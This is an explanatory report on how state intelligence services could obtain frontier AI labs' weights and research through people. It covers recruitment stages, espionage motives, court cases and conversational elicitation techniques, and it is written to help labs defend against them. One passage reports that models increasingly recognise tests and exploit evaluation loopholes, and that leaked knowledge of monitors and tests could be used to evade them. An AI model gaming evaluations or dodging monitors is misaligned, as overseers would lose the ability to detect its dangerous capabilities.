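# Protecting frontier model weights and alignment research from state-backed human intelligence

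## What spies would want from an AI lab, and why people are a route to it

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Competitors would pay for their secrets, and some of those secrets would also be valuable to foreign governments. An intelligence service can try to steal them by breaking into a lab's computers. It can also collect them through people, which is called human intelligence. For example, it might recruit an employee, get one of its own people hired, or draw an engineer into conversation at a conference. An insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. This includes an engineer who sells a file as well as one who explains too much over dinner.

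Two studies from RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, set out what labs have to protect and from whom. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers the theft of finished models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the same framework to the know-how behind them.

### What a state would gain

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. RAND started with weights because that one file combines the results of the computing power, the data and the researchers' improvements to the method. Estimates available in 2024 put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. By contrast, running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

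A thief also escapes the lab's controls, as Sella Nevo, who worked on both studies, explained in a podcast interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The lab can monitor how customers use its model over the internet, but not once the model runs on somebody else's machines. A little further training can then remove the refusals that the lab trained in. A stolen model goes out of date, and Nevo accepted that this matters in economic competition between states, although even there a theft might save the thief years. Being out of date matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out.

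Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods for refining a model after its main training run, and ways to make it cheaper to run. They are valuable partly because they make training more efficient. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. A state one year behind in these methods that caught up by theft could therefore get the same performance from roughly a third of the computing power, which is a large gain for a country short of advanced chips.

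Stolen weights let a state use one model, while stolen research insights help it build several more. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A state that had stolen this method before researchers described it publicly would have had no model to run, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful.

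A stolen training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could still sell it to a better-equipped buyer. Some insights stay valuable for years, others only for weeks until somebody else finds the same thing. But using stolen research may be starting to require fewer resources. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. These techniques are often cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download.

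Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as intended and on checking whether they do. Neither RAND study treats it as a separate target, but part of it counts as algorithmic insight. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, improves a model's alignment as well as its usefulness. The rest includes knowledge of safeguards and tests, such as which requests a filter blocks, what a monitor flags, and which questions a lab asks a model before releasing it. An attacker who knew these things could search for gaps in private before trying anything against the live system, and a developer could use them to train a model to pass the tests.

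Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A leaked test would be even less reliable if its questions ended up in training data. Even so, the case for secrecy is weaker for alignment research than for weights. If a foreign lab steals a method for making models more honest, it is hard to identify who is harmed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights labs should share or guard.

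### A file and a conversation

Frontier model weights are large files. RAND placed those of 2024 in the terabyte range and expected them to grow. A model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the file, would take up one terabyte at one byte per parameter, or two terabytes at two bytes. Sending two terabytes over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours. This gives a security team time to notice the transfer, and the team can also cap how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights.

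Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate how easily insights travel with the example of an idea that one researcher can explain to another in a 30-minute call. At 150 words a minute, the call comes to 4,500 words, or about 27,000 bytes of text. A two-terabyte file is more than 70 million times larger. A cap on outgoing data would not catch the call, and the speaker would not need to copy anything.

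Some insights are much bulkier than this. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which is too much for anyone to memorize. But bulkier insights aren't necessarily more valuable. The transformer's attention mechanism, which modern language models are built on, is compact enough that experts at the 2025 workshop behind the study thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

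Weights are also easier to confine than ideas. A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and off every laptop, as RAND recommends from the second of its five security levels upwards. Researchers can't confine ideas this way, because their work requires them to put ideas into code, slides, chat messages and whiteboard sketches, and they still remember them when they go home. Knowledge from alignment research mostly leaks in the same way as other ideas. A full set of test questions is a document, but the fact someone needs to evade a monitor may fit in a sentence.

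People are a weak point for weights as well, because somebody has to have access to them. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation to show how quickly the risk builds up. If a chief executive is 98% confident in each of 50 employees with full read access to the weights, the chance that all 50 prove trustworthy is 0.98^50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% risk of a leak. With ten employees, the risk falls to 18%. With 50, the executive would need to be about 99.8% sure of each to bring it down to 10%.

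The calculation assumes that employees decide independently of each other, and the 98% is illustrative rather than measured. It works as an argument about headcount, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about what follows from it. Some said that weights could not be secure unless labs cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

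### Seven routes through people

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list seven ways of getting at a lab's secrets through human beings:

- Bribes and cooperation: an adversary pays or persuades someone with access, or finds an employee who already has a grievance or a cause.
- Extortion: the adversary threatens someone with physical, legal or financial harm, often after first coaxing them into a small breach that it can hold over them.
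- Seduction: someone working for a foreign service starts a romantic or sexual relationship with an employee for the sake of information and lasting access.
- Candidate placement: a service trains its own people and helps them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs.
- Organisational leverage: investments or grants that look innocent give the adversary a financial or legal hold over the lab itself, which it then uses to force access.
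- Former employees: people who have left pass on what they know, for money, for a career or out of conviction, and sometimes without realising that it was secret.
- Elicitation: someone draws protected information out of an employee through ordinary-seeming conversation.

The 2024 list, drawn up for weights, had five routes. It had no separate entries for seduction, former employees or elicitation, but it included one that the later list omits, in which a company's own leaders agree to give access. The change of target explains the addition of former employees and elicitation, since a former employee or a talkative current one can give away an insight without touching a file.

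Several of these routes work on people who would never knowingly help a foreign state. RAND points out that recruiters need not say whom they work for and can fit their story to the listener. A recruiter might pose as an advocate of openness to an employee who finds the lab too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. Much of insider risk comes from mistakes and careless habits rather than bad intent.

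### Five classes of attacker

How much protection a lab needs depends on who might attack it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, which describes defences that can withstand it. The 2026 study uses the same scale.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
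| 1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: likely to stop most opportunistic professional attempts |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders, who have less money and skill but real access | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
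| 4 | 100 people from several professions, one year, with state infrastructure | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations by leading states |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

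The wording is weaker for the highest level, SL5, where the claim is only "plausible" rather than "likely". In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Class 4 operations may be the more practical worry for most labs. The leading states can each run more than 100 of them a year, and a hundred at full budget would cost about as much as one class 5 operation.

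A lab might aim for SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its insights if it thinks adversaries are more likely to target the weights. In the scheme by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, each level builds on the one below, and staff checks become stricter at higher levels.

RAND puts insiders in class 3 of this scale, beside criminal syndicates, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. That fits a disgruntled researcher who acts alone. State operations belong in classes 4 and 5, whose teams include specialists in human intelligence, and a researcher recruited by such a team combines an insider's access with a state's money, training and patience. A lab that has reached SL3 has prepared for the lone employee but should not assume it is ready for the recruited one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address state-planted operatives only at SL4, where they rely on limiting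 how much any one person can access, and they concede that such operatives remain difficult to detect.

### How the experts ranked the threats

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study on 20 July 2026, but most of its evidence dates from 2025. Ten specialists attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten took part remotely in their own time. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on what attackers could do and how well defences would work. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

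Participants rated, yes or no, whether each attack method was feasible and whether a lab could counter it. The researchers combined the answers into a five-point scale, then compared attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences to see where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict. The final catalogue has 44 methods, most of them technical.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, workshop participants consistently called human intelligence the highest-priority threat to insights, and the panel rated such threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even an amateur with $1,000 could exploit what a former employee knows, because this depends more on a lab's lapses than on the attacker's skill.

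The panel was small, and only three of its twenty members specialised in human intelligence. One worked in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the panel was therefore judging a threat outside its own field. This may strengthen the finding, since software and hardware engineers had no professional reason to put spies first, but many of them may have been passing on a general impression. Background certainly affected other answers. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential.

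The ratings are experts' yes-or-no judgments of whether an attack can work, so they do not measure how easily or how often it would succeed. The published study also describes the ranking in words, without a table of scores, so readers cannot tell how far ahead human intelligence ranked.

The earlier study partly supports the finding. The roughly thirty experts RAND interviewed for it broadly agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk and deserved serious effort, but they disagreed widely about how feasible particular human-intelligence attacks were. Both studies collected judgements about what attackers could do to an AI lab and did not count how often such attacks had happened.

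## How foreign services recruit people who already work at a company

A foreign intelligence service that wants a lab's secrets can try to recruit someone the lab already trusts. Counterintelligence training commonly divides recruitment into five stages: spotting, assessing, developing, asking and handling. During the first three, the employee may do nothing wrong and may not know that a government is involved.

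### The five stages

Spotting means finding people who have access to what the service wants, or who work near someone who does. Job titles, conference programmes and the author lists of research papers show who works on what. According to *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper from the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association, Chinese operations have also gathered personal, financial, medical and legal records by breaking into government and company databases. The employee usually sees nothing, or at most a connection request from a stranger on a professional networking site. An employer cannot see a stranger reading a profile, but it may hear that several people on one team have had similar messages from the same unknown consultancy.

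When assessing an employee, the service tries to work out what they can access and what might persuade them to share it. Stolen records can reveal some of this, such as debts. To learn the rest, someone has to befriend the employee and ask about their job, boss, money or family abroad. A colleague who is present might notice that the new friend is more interested in who has access to what than in the work itself.

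Developing is usually the slow part. The recruiter builds a relationship and gets the employee used to small exchanges, such as a paid trip or a fee for a short report using only public information. To the employee, this looks like a friendship or a promising side job. The requests then move gradually towards non-public material, and each fee makes it harder for the employee to stop or tell anyone. Other people could notice undeclared outside work, trips that don't fit known plans, or a new contact the employee is reluctant to discuss.

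In the asking stage, often called the pitch, the recruiter openly requests secrets. The recruiter may still be lying about whom they represent, but the employee now knows that agreeing would betray the employer. Colleagues are unlikely to witness the pitch, but an employee who refuses can warn the lab if they feel safe doing so. Some recruiters never ask openly, because the small steps have already got them what they wanted.

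Handling begins once the employee has agreed. The handler sets tasks, arranges payment and a discreet way to communicate, and tries to keep the employee committed. This stage leaves the most traces because the employee has to collect material. An employer could notice searches outside the employee's own projects, repeated copying, or access at odd hours, and colleagues could notice unexplained money. These signs often have innocent explanations.

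The recruitment process can be much shorter. INSA cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that recruiters find ordinary civilians through Telegram and the chat functions of online games, and adds that the recruits often don't realise they are dealing with an intelligence service. INSA believes foreign adversaries have increasingly targeted people over the past decade because technical defences have improved. That is plausible, but the paper gives no figures for the shift.

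### Why people spy, and how many of them offer

Writers on espionage often sum up the motives for spying as MICE: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The list has no separate category for a grievance against an employer or for divided loyalty, meaning an attachment to another country that competes with loyalty to one's own. Coercion includes threats against relatives within a foreign state's reach, which can work even on an employee who has no debts, secrets or complaints.

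The main public figures on how common these motives are come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research office. Its report *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. It compares those who began in 1947–1979, 1980–1989 and 1990–2015.

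Of the 67 people in the most recent group, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60% of the recruits, and family or friends recruited the other 40%. Foreign services therefore recruited about 16 of the 67 people, or 24%, which means the five stages fit only about a quarter of the recent cases from the beginning. Volunteers most often started by contacting a foreign embassy, so the foreign service didn't have to find them.

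Money was a motive for 28% of the recent group, down from 41% in the earliest group and 45% in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second at 22%. Disgruntlement and ingratiation (the wish to please someone) nearly tied for third, and more people than before sought recognition. About 68% received no payment, which fits the smaller role of money, although a quarter of the group never passed anything on and so had delivered nothing to be paid for.

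These percentages are based on few people, and the gap between money and divided loyalties is about four individuals. Categories also vary between editions of the research. The Washington Times (2008) covered an earlier PERSEREC report that listed 37 Americans known to have spied since 1990. Ideology or allegiance to a foreign power or cause was the sole or main motive for 17 of them (46%), and money for 10 (27%). The share for money is close to the later one, but the 46% includes ideology as well as foreign allegiance, so it isn't comparable with Herbig's 22%. Older PERSEREC figures also show that grievance was far more common among volunteers than among recruits, and that coercion was rare.

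The authorities found out about all of these people. Suppose they catch volunteers at twice the rate of recruits, perhaps because volunteers walk into embassies that the FBI watches, while trained handlers teach recruits to be careful. If there were 60 volunteers for every 40 recruits among caught spies, there would then be 30 for every 40 among all spies, and volunteers would make up 43% of the total instead of 60%. Nobody knows the ratio of detection rates, so the data cannot show which kind of spy is more common.

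The low count of coercion cases also calls for caution, because researchers have to infer motives from court records and press reports, and someone whose relatives are under threat has good reason to keep quiet. The low count does not show that a lab can ignore coercion.

The data also lack a comparison group of people with the same debts or grievances who never spied, so they can't show how reliable these motives are as warning signs. In a hypothetical lab with 2,000 staff, two of them spies, half of the spies and 5% of everyone else might have had an angry dispute with management. Investigating everyone who had such a dispute would then turn up one spy and about 100 innocent people.

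The study is also a limited guide to AI companies because it covers only Americans, and 78% of the recent group committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, which is passing national security information, usually classified, to a foreign government. Many employees of AI companies are foreign nationals, and most handle commercial secrets, so the court cases below are closer to a lab's situation, though there are only two of them.

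### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helps the graphics chips in its data centres run AI workloads efficiently, and his job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded these to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The trade secrets fell into seven categories, which covered Google's own AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training large models.

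Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports the government's count of 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 42 megabytes of plain text. A cap on outgoing data that could stop terabytes of weights from leaving would have let all of it through.

Google already had many of the controls that security advisers recommend. It restricted these secrets to staff whose work involved them, logged transfers out of its network, trained employees to protect confidential material and automatically limited network access for people travelling in China. Ding copied text from Google's files into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. According to prosecutors, this helped him avoid immediate detection. He also persuaded a colleague to scan his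 badge at the office entrance on three days in December 2023, so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, Ding received emails from the chief executive of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company. The emails showed that the company had offered to make him chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding then spent five months in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he was running his own start-up in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That November he sent its members a document that said of Google's platform, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His contract barred competing work, and he did not tell Google about either company.

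In December 2023 Ding prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme. Prosecutors described such programmes as Chinese state schemes that offer salaries, research funds, laboratory space or other rewards to people who do research abroad and bring their knowledge to China. Ding wrote that his product would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. INSA cites a review that found Chinese universities or professors were involved in more than 60, or about 7%, of 865 cases of Chinese espionage, economic espionage and illegal technology exports. It attributes most research theft from US universities to the prospect of a better career in China's academic system.

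A state talent programme can replace the early stages of recruitment. The state advertises a reward and researchers come forward with proposals, so no officer has to spot or befriend them. Applying isn't theft, and an applicant may have only their own expertise to offer, but an employer who discovers an undisclosed application has reason to ask what the applicant has promised to bring.

Google first noticed Ding when it detected further documents that he had uploaded to a second personal account on 2 December 2023, while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies. Google locked his laptop and searched his network history only after learning on 29 December that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing as its chief executive. It found the earlier uploads more than 19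 months after the first one. Ding had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding downloaded the stolen files to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He had therefore already signed the statement that he had deleted everything.

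In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that it does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News.

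Prosecutors failed to meet even this lower standard. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August 2026 but let the theft convictions stand. He did so because of the order of events. Prosecutors had argued at trial that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 onwards. They replied that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that the download in December was part of the same crime. Chhabria objected at a hearing that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

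MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Judge Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. He wrote that the evidence suggested at most that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

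On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The maximum was ten years for each theft count. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

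### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

The Saudi case at Twitter involved a different kind of secret, confidential information about users. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, worked at Twitter's San Francisco headquarters from 2013 to 2015 as a media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa. Collins (2026) reported on SCOTUSblog that the role gave him access to a tool that could retrieve users' private, identifying data. Abouammo passed confidential information about Saudi dissidents who used Twitter to a Saudi official, who wired him $300,000, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary on a website for federal defence lawyers.

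Abouammo's job would have made an approach hard to recognise. Someone who manages a platform's partnerships in a region has ordinary reasons to deal with officials there, so his colleagues, and perhaps Abouammo himself, would have seen nothing odd in the first contacts. The requests for private data and the payment were much clearer warning signs. His access is harder to justify than Ding's, because building media partnerships doesn't obviously require a tool that reveals who is behind an anonymous account.

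A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022, and the court sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2024 but ordered a judge to reconsider the sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025). On 11 June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for him on a separate charge of falsifying an invoice to obstruct the FBI. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that prosecutors should have brought that charge in Seattle, where he lived at the time, not in California. The ruling did not question what he had done at Twitter.

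### Private gain, benefit to a state, and direction by a spy service

People often call any theft with a foreign connection "espionage", but there are three different kinds. An employee may steal for private gain, for instance to start a company. An employee may steal to benefit a state, with or without that state's knowledge. Or an intelligence service may direct the theft by choosing the target and running the employee. These kinds can overlap, since an employee directed by a service may also do it for the money.

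Peter Williams, an Australian who worked for a US defence contractor, stole eight of its hacking tools between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes the broker as openly reselling such tools to customers including the Russian government.

| Case | For private gain | Meant to benefit a state | Directed by an intelligence service |
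|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Supported: he sought a salary, shares and investment | A jury agreed, but the judge found the evidence insufficient | No evidence at trial |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Supported: he received $300,000 | Supported: he gave the data to a Saudi official | Possible: an official paid him, but that alone doesn't show that a spy service ran him |
| Williams, defence contractor | Supported: he sold the tools | Uncertain: the Russian government was one of the broker's customers | None shown |

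People mislabel Ding's case more often than any other. In March 2024, the US Department of Justice initially brought only four theft charges and described him as secretly working "to enrich himself and two companies" in China. It added espionage charges eleven months later, but the judge threw those out. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reported that in October 2026, after that ruling, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three investment entities tied to MiraclePlus. The law behind the sanctions covers foreign parties that engage in significant trade-secret theft or benefit from it, so the sanctions are not evidence that the Chinese state directed Ding.

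A failed espionage charge doesn't prove that no state was involved either, because such charges are hard to see through to a conviction. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* describes how US prosecutors dropped the first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company in the middle of the trial and gave up the right to bring the charges again. Plain theft charges can carry a longer sentence than Ding's. Chenguang Gong, an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from his employer, received 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. He had pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets on missile detection and tracking.

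What a lab should look for depends on whether an insider was recruited by a foreign service or is acting for himself. If Google had searched only for employees with a foreign handler, it would have had no reason to stop Ding, whose known contacts were business partners and investors. A government may still get the secrets, since it can buy, demand or steal them from the start-up that holds them.

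### Where a lab could break the sequence

A lab can do little about spotting. It could keep the names of people with full access to weights off public profiles, but researchers build careers on published papers, and hiding who writes them would do more harm than good. The easiest measure against assessing is to tell staff what being assessed feels like, so that a stranger's interest in who can reach which system seems odd to them at the time.

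The best time for a lab to intervene is the developing stage, because the employee has something to report and has usually done nothing seriously wrong. A lab could ask staff to declare paid outside work, start-up roles and talent-programme applications, and quickly tell them what is acceptable. If the answer is usually no, people will stop asking. Declarations will not catch someone who lies, as Ding did, so for staff with the most sensitive access, whatever their nationality, a lab could also check declarations against public company records and lists of start-up founders. Rongshu's chief executive was introducing Ding to investors as chief technology officer in April 2023, eight months before Google found out about Zhisuan.

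Once a recruiter asks for sensitive information, the lab depends on the employee to report it. Someone who has already accepted a fee for a harmless report may fear that admitting it will end their career, and the recruiter can use that fear. A lab could promise in advance that people who report an approach early will keep their jobs, even if they made small mistakes first. The promise would need to exclude anyone who had already handed over secrets.

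Technical controls matter at the handling stage, because the employee has to collect and move material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce formal insider-threat programmes at SL3, in which a team pieces together signs that seem minor on their own. The Ding case suggests that when this team discovers a suspicious transfer, it should search the person's whole history before accepting an explanation. Google had logged Ding's activity and found the old uploads once it looked. Looking on 8 December 2023 would have revealed them three weeks earlier, before he moved the files to his own computer. The files would still have reached his personal account, where the first had been since May 2022.

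Most people in Herbig's recent group were volunteers, who skip the stages at which a recruiter could reveal the attempt. To guard against volunteers, a lab has to rely more on limiting each person's access and on dealing with grievances before they become a motive. AI labs employ people with strong views on safety and openness, and some will think their employer reckless. Treating those critics as suspects would mostly catch innocent people and teach the rest to keep quiet. A credible way to raise such objections inside the lab or with a regulator gives angry employees an alternative to contacting a foreign embassy.

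## How information is drawn out at conferences, in invited talks and online

Elicitation draws out information through conversation, so an employee who has no grievance and would refuse any bribe can still give away a lab's research without deciding to betray their employer. Elicitation leaves little evidence, because asking a scientist about her work at a conference is legal and normal.

The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a guide for US defence workers, lists seven common methods that together appear in more than 80% of targeting cases. Elicitation and recruitment count as one method, approaches at conferences as another, and approaches through academia as a third. The 80% can't be used to estimate how much spying happens through conversation, because the list also includes suspicious activity on computer networks and the guide gives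 no figure for each method.

### Four ways to get an expert talking

Flattery is the simplest technique. A stranger tells a researcher that her paper changed how his group works, then asks how she solved the hard part. Few people outside her field can appreciate her work, so she is glad to meet an admirer who understands it. Praise can work even when it is insincere, according to *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

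Another technique is deliberate error, in which the collector says something false and waits for a correction. Scientists are trained to spot mistakes, and staying silent about one feels like agreeing with it. People who correct a mistake also tend to explain why it is wrong, and the explanation may be more useful to the collector than the fact itself. The technique also works in writing. The Center for Development of Security Excellence warns that intelligence services send experts research papers to review in the hope that they will fix the mistakes.

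A collector can also trade confidences by sharing something that sounds private, such as a failed experiment at his own company. The expert then feels she owes him something similar. His story may be invented, or he may have got it from someone else in the same way. *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security at US defence contractors, covers this technique along with flattery and false statements.

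A collector using the "assumed knowledge" technique talks as if he already knows the secret, so the expert sees no harm in confirming it or adding a detail. This is a particular problem in AI, where staff move between companies and rumours about training methods spread quickly, so a researcher may not know whether something is still secret.

Collectors can combine these techniques and spread their questions over several people. The DCSA bulletin *Elicitation* (2025) warns that facts that seem harmless individually can be damaging when combined, and it counts criminals and corporate competitors among the collectors.

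### What experiments have found

Much of the experimental research on elicitation tests a method named after Hanns Scharff, who interrogated captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War. Psychologists have reduced his method to five tactics: being friendly, not pressing for information, appearing to know everything already, making claims for the other person to confirm or deny, and showing no special interest in new information. They usually compare the method with a "direct approach", in which the interviewer asks open and specific questions.

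*Eliciting human intelligence*, a thesis on the Scharff technique, reports an early test of it. Sixty people received information about a fictional terrorist attack and played sources in a phone interview, with instructions to cooperate only partly. The Scharff tactics produced more new information than direct questions. Sources interviewed with those tactics underestimated how much they had revealed, while those asked direct questions overestimated it. The sources in a second experiment, with 119 participants, also underestimated how much they had revealed.

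*Eliciting Intelligence Using the Scharff-Technique* (2014) found the same two effects. It also compared correct claims, which the source could confirm, with false ones, which the source could deny, and found that correct claims better hid what the interviewer wanted to know. Deliberately making false claims may therefore be riskier for the interviewer than awareness leaflets suggest, at least with people who are on their guard.

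Other results were weaker. *Eliciting information from small cells of sources* tested 180 people in groups of three, whom interviewers questioned one by one. The Scharff technique produced no more new information than direct questions did. Sources again underestimated their own contribution and overestimated how much the others in their group had revealed. In *Gathering human intelligence via repeated interviewing* (2017), the technique produced more information over three interviews, but the underestimation was not statistically significant. A CREST summary describes both the gain in information and the underestimation as consistent, which is too strong given these two studies.

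CREST also explains why the technique might work. People who want to hold something back try to guess what the interviewer already knows and what he is after. A direct question suggests that he knows little and shows them what to protect. If he seems to know everything, they may give him new details, thinking he already has them. *Eliciting information from human sources* tested handlers, the officers who run informants. Handlers trained in the technique made claims and asked few or no questions. They collected more information than untrained handlers, even though their sources thought them less eager for it.

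Role-played interviews are an imperfect guide to conferences. The participants were guarding a made-up story and lost nothing by revealing it, whereas a researcher who says too much could lose her job. They also knew that the interviewer wanted information, but a researcher at a conference dinner does not know this about the person she is talking to. The role of a partly cooperative source does fit conferences well, because someone presenting a poster wants to explain the published work and keep the rest back.

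The studies compared elicitation with direct questioning, so they don't measure how much more a trained collector would learn at a conference than any curious colleague. The sources' poor sense of what they had revealed seems more likely to carry over to conferences, because it depends on what they think the listener already knows. If it does, a lab can't rely on staff to notice when they have said too much.

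### Yanjun Xu and the engineer from GE Aviation

In March 2017, Chen Feng contacted David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation, through LinkedIn. Chen claimed to head the international exchange office at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and he invited Zheng to give a talk there. Zheng specialised in composite jet-engine fan blades, which only GE was producing.

According to the appeal court's opinion in the case, *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), Zheng agreed to speak during a trip to see his family. He told Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information, but he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before leaving, he downloaded five export-controlled GE training documents to his personal computer without permission.

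At the university, Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui" from a provincial science association, who ate with him before and after the talk. Qu Hui was really Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's civilian intelligence agency, the Ministry of State Security. Chen gave Zheng $3,500, which Zheng understood had come from Xu. *Criminal Complaint*, an affidavit by the FBI agent Hull (2018), adds that Zheng later asked the university to delete its copies of his slides and sent a version with some of the content removed. He apparently realised that he had shown too much, though the audience had already seen it.

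Before visits like this, according to Davis, Xu briefed local aviation experts on the technology he wanted. They met the guest during the trip, then judged the value of what they had learned and whether to ask for more. A speaker in this position takes questions from people who know which technology their side lacks.

The FBI began investigating the trip and interviewed Zheng that November. He agreed to cooperate, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him. His later contact with Xu took place under FBI direction, with help from GE. The requests grew over the following months:

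| Date | Request to Zheng | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Give a talk in Nanjing, with travel costs covered | He accepted without telling GE |
| May 2017 | Cover the latest uses of the material, and its design and manufacture | He spoke on 2 June and received $3,500 |
| November 2017 | Come back for another exchange | He was now working with the FBI |
| January 2018 | Send information on system specifications and the design process | He sent a two-page GE document, with GE's cooperation |
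| February 2018 | Answer a list of technical questions about fan blades | He warned that some involved commercial secrets, and Xu suggested discussing them in person |
| February 2018 | Send a list of the files on his work laptop | He sent a heavily edited list that GE had approved |
| February and March 2018 | Bring the laptop to Europe and copy its files to a portable drive | He agreed to a meeting |

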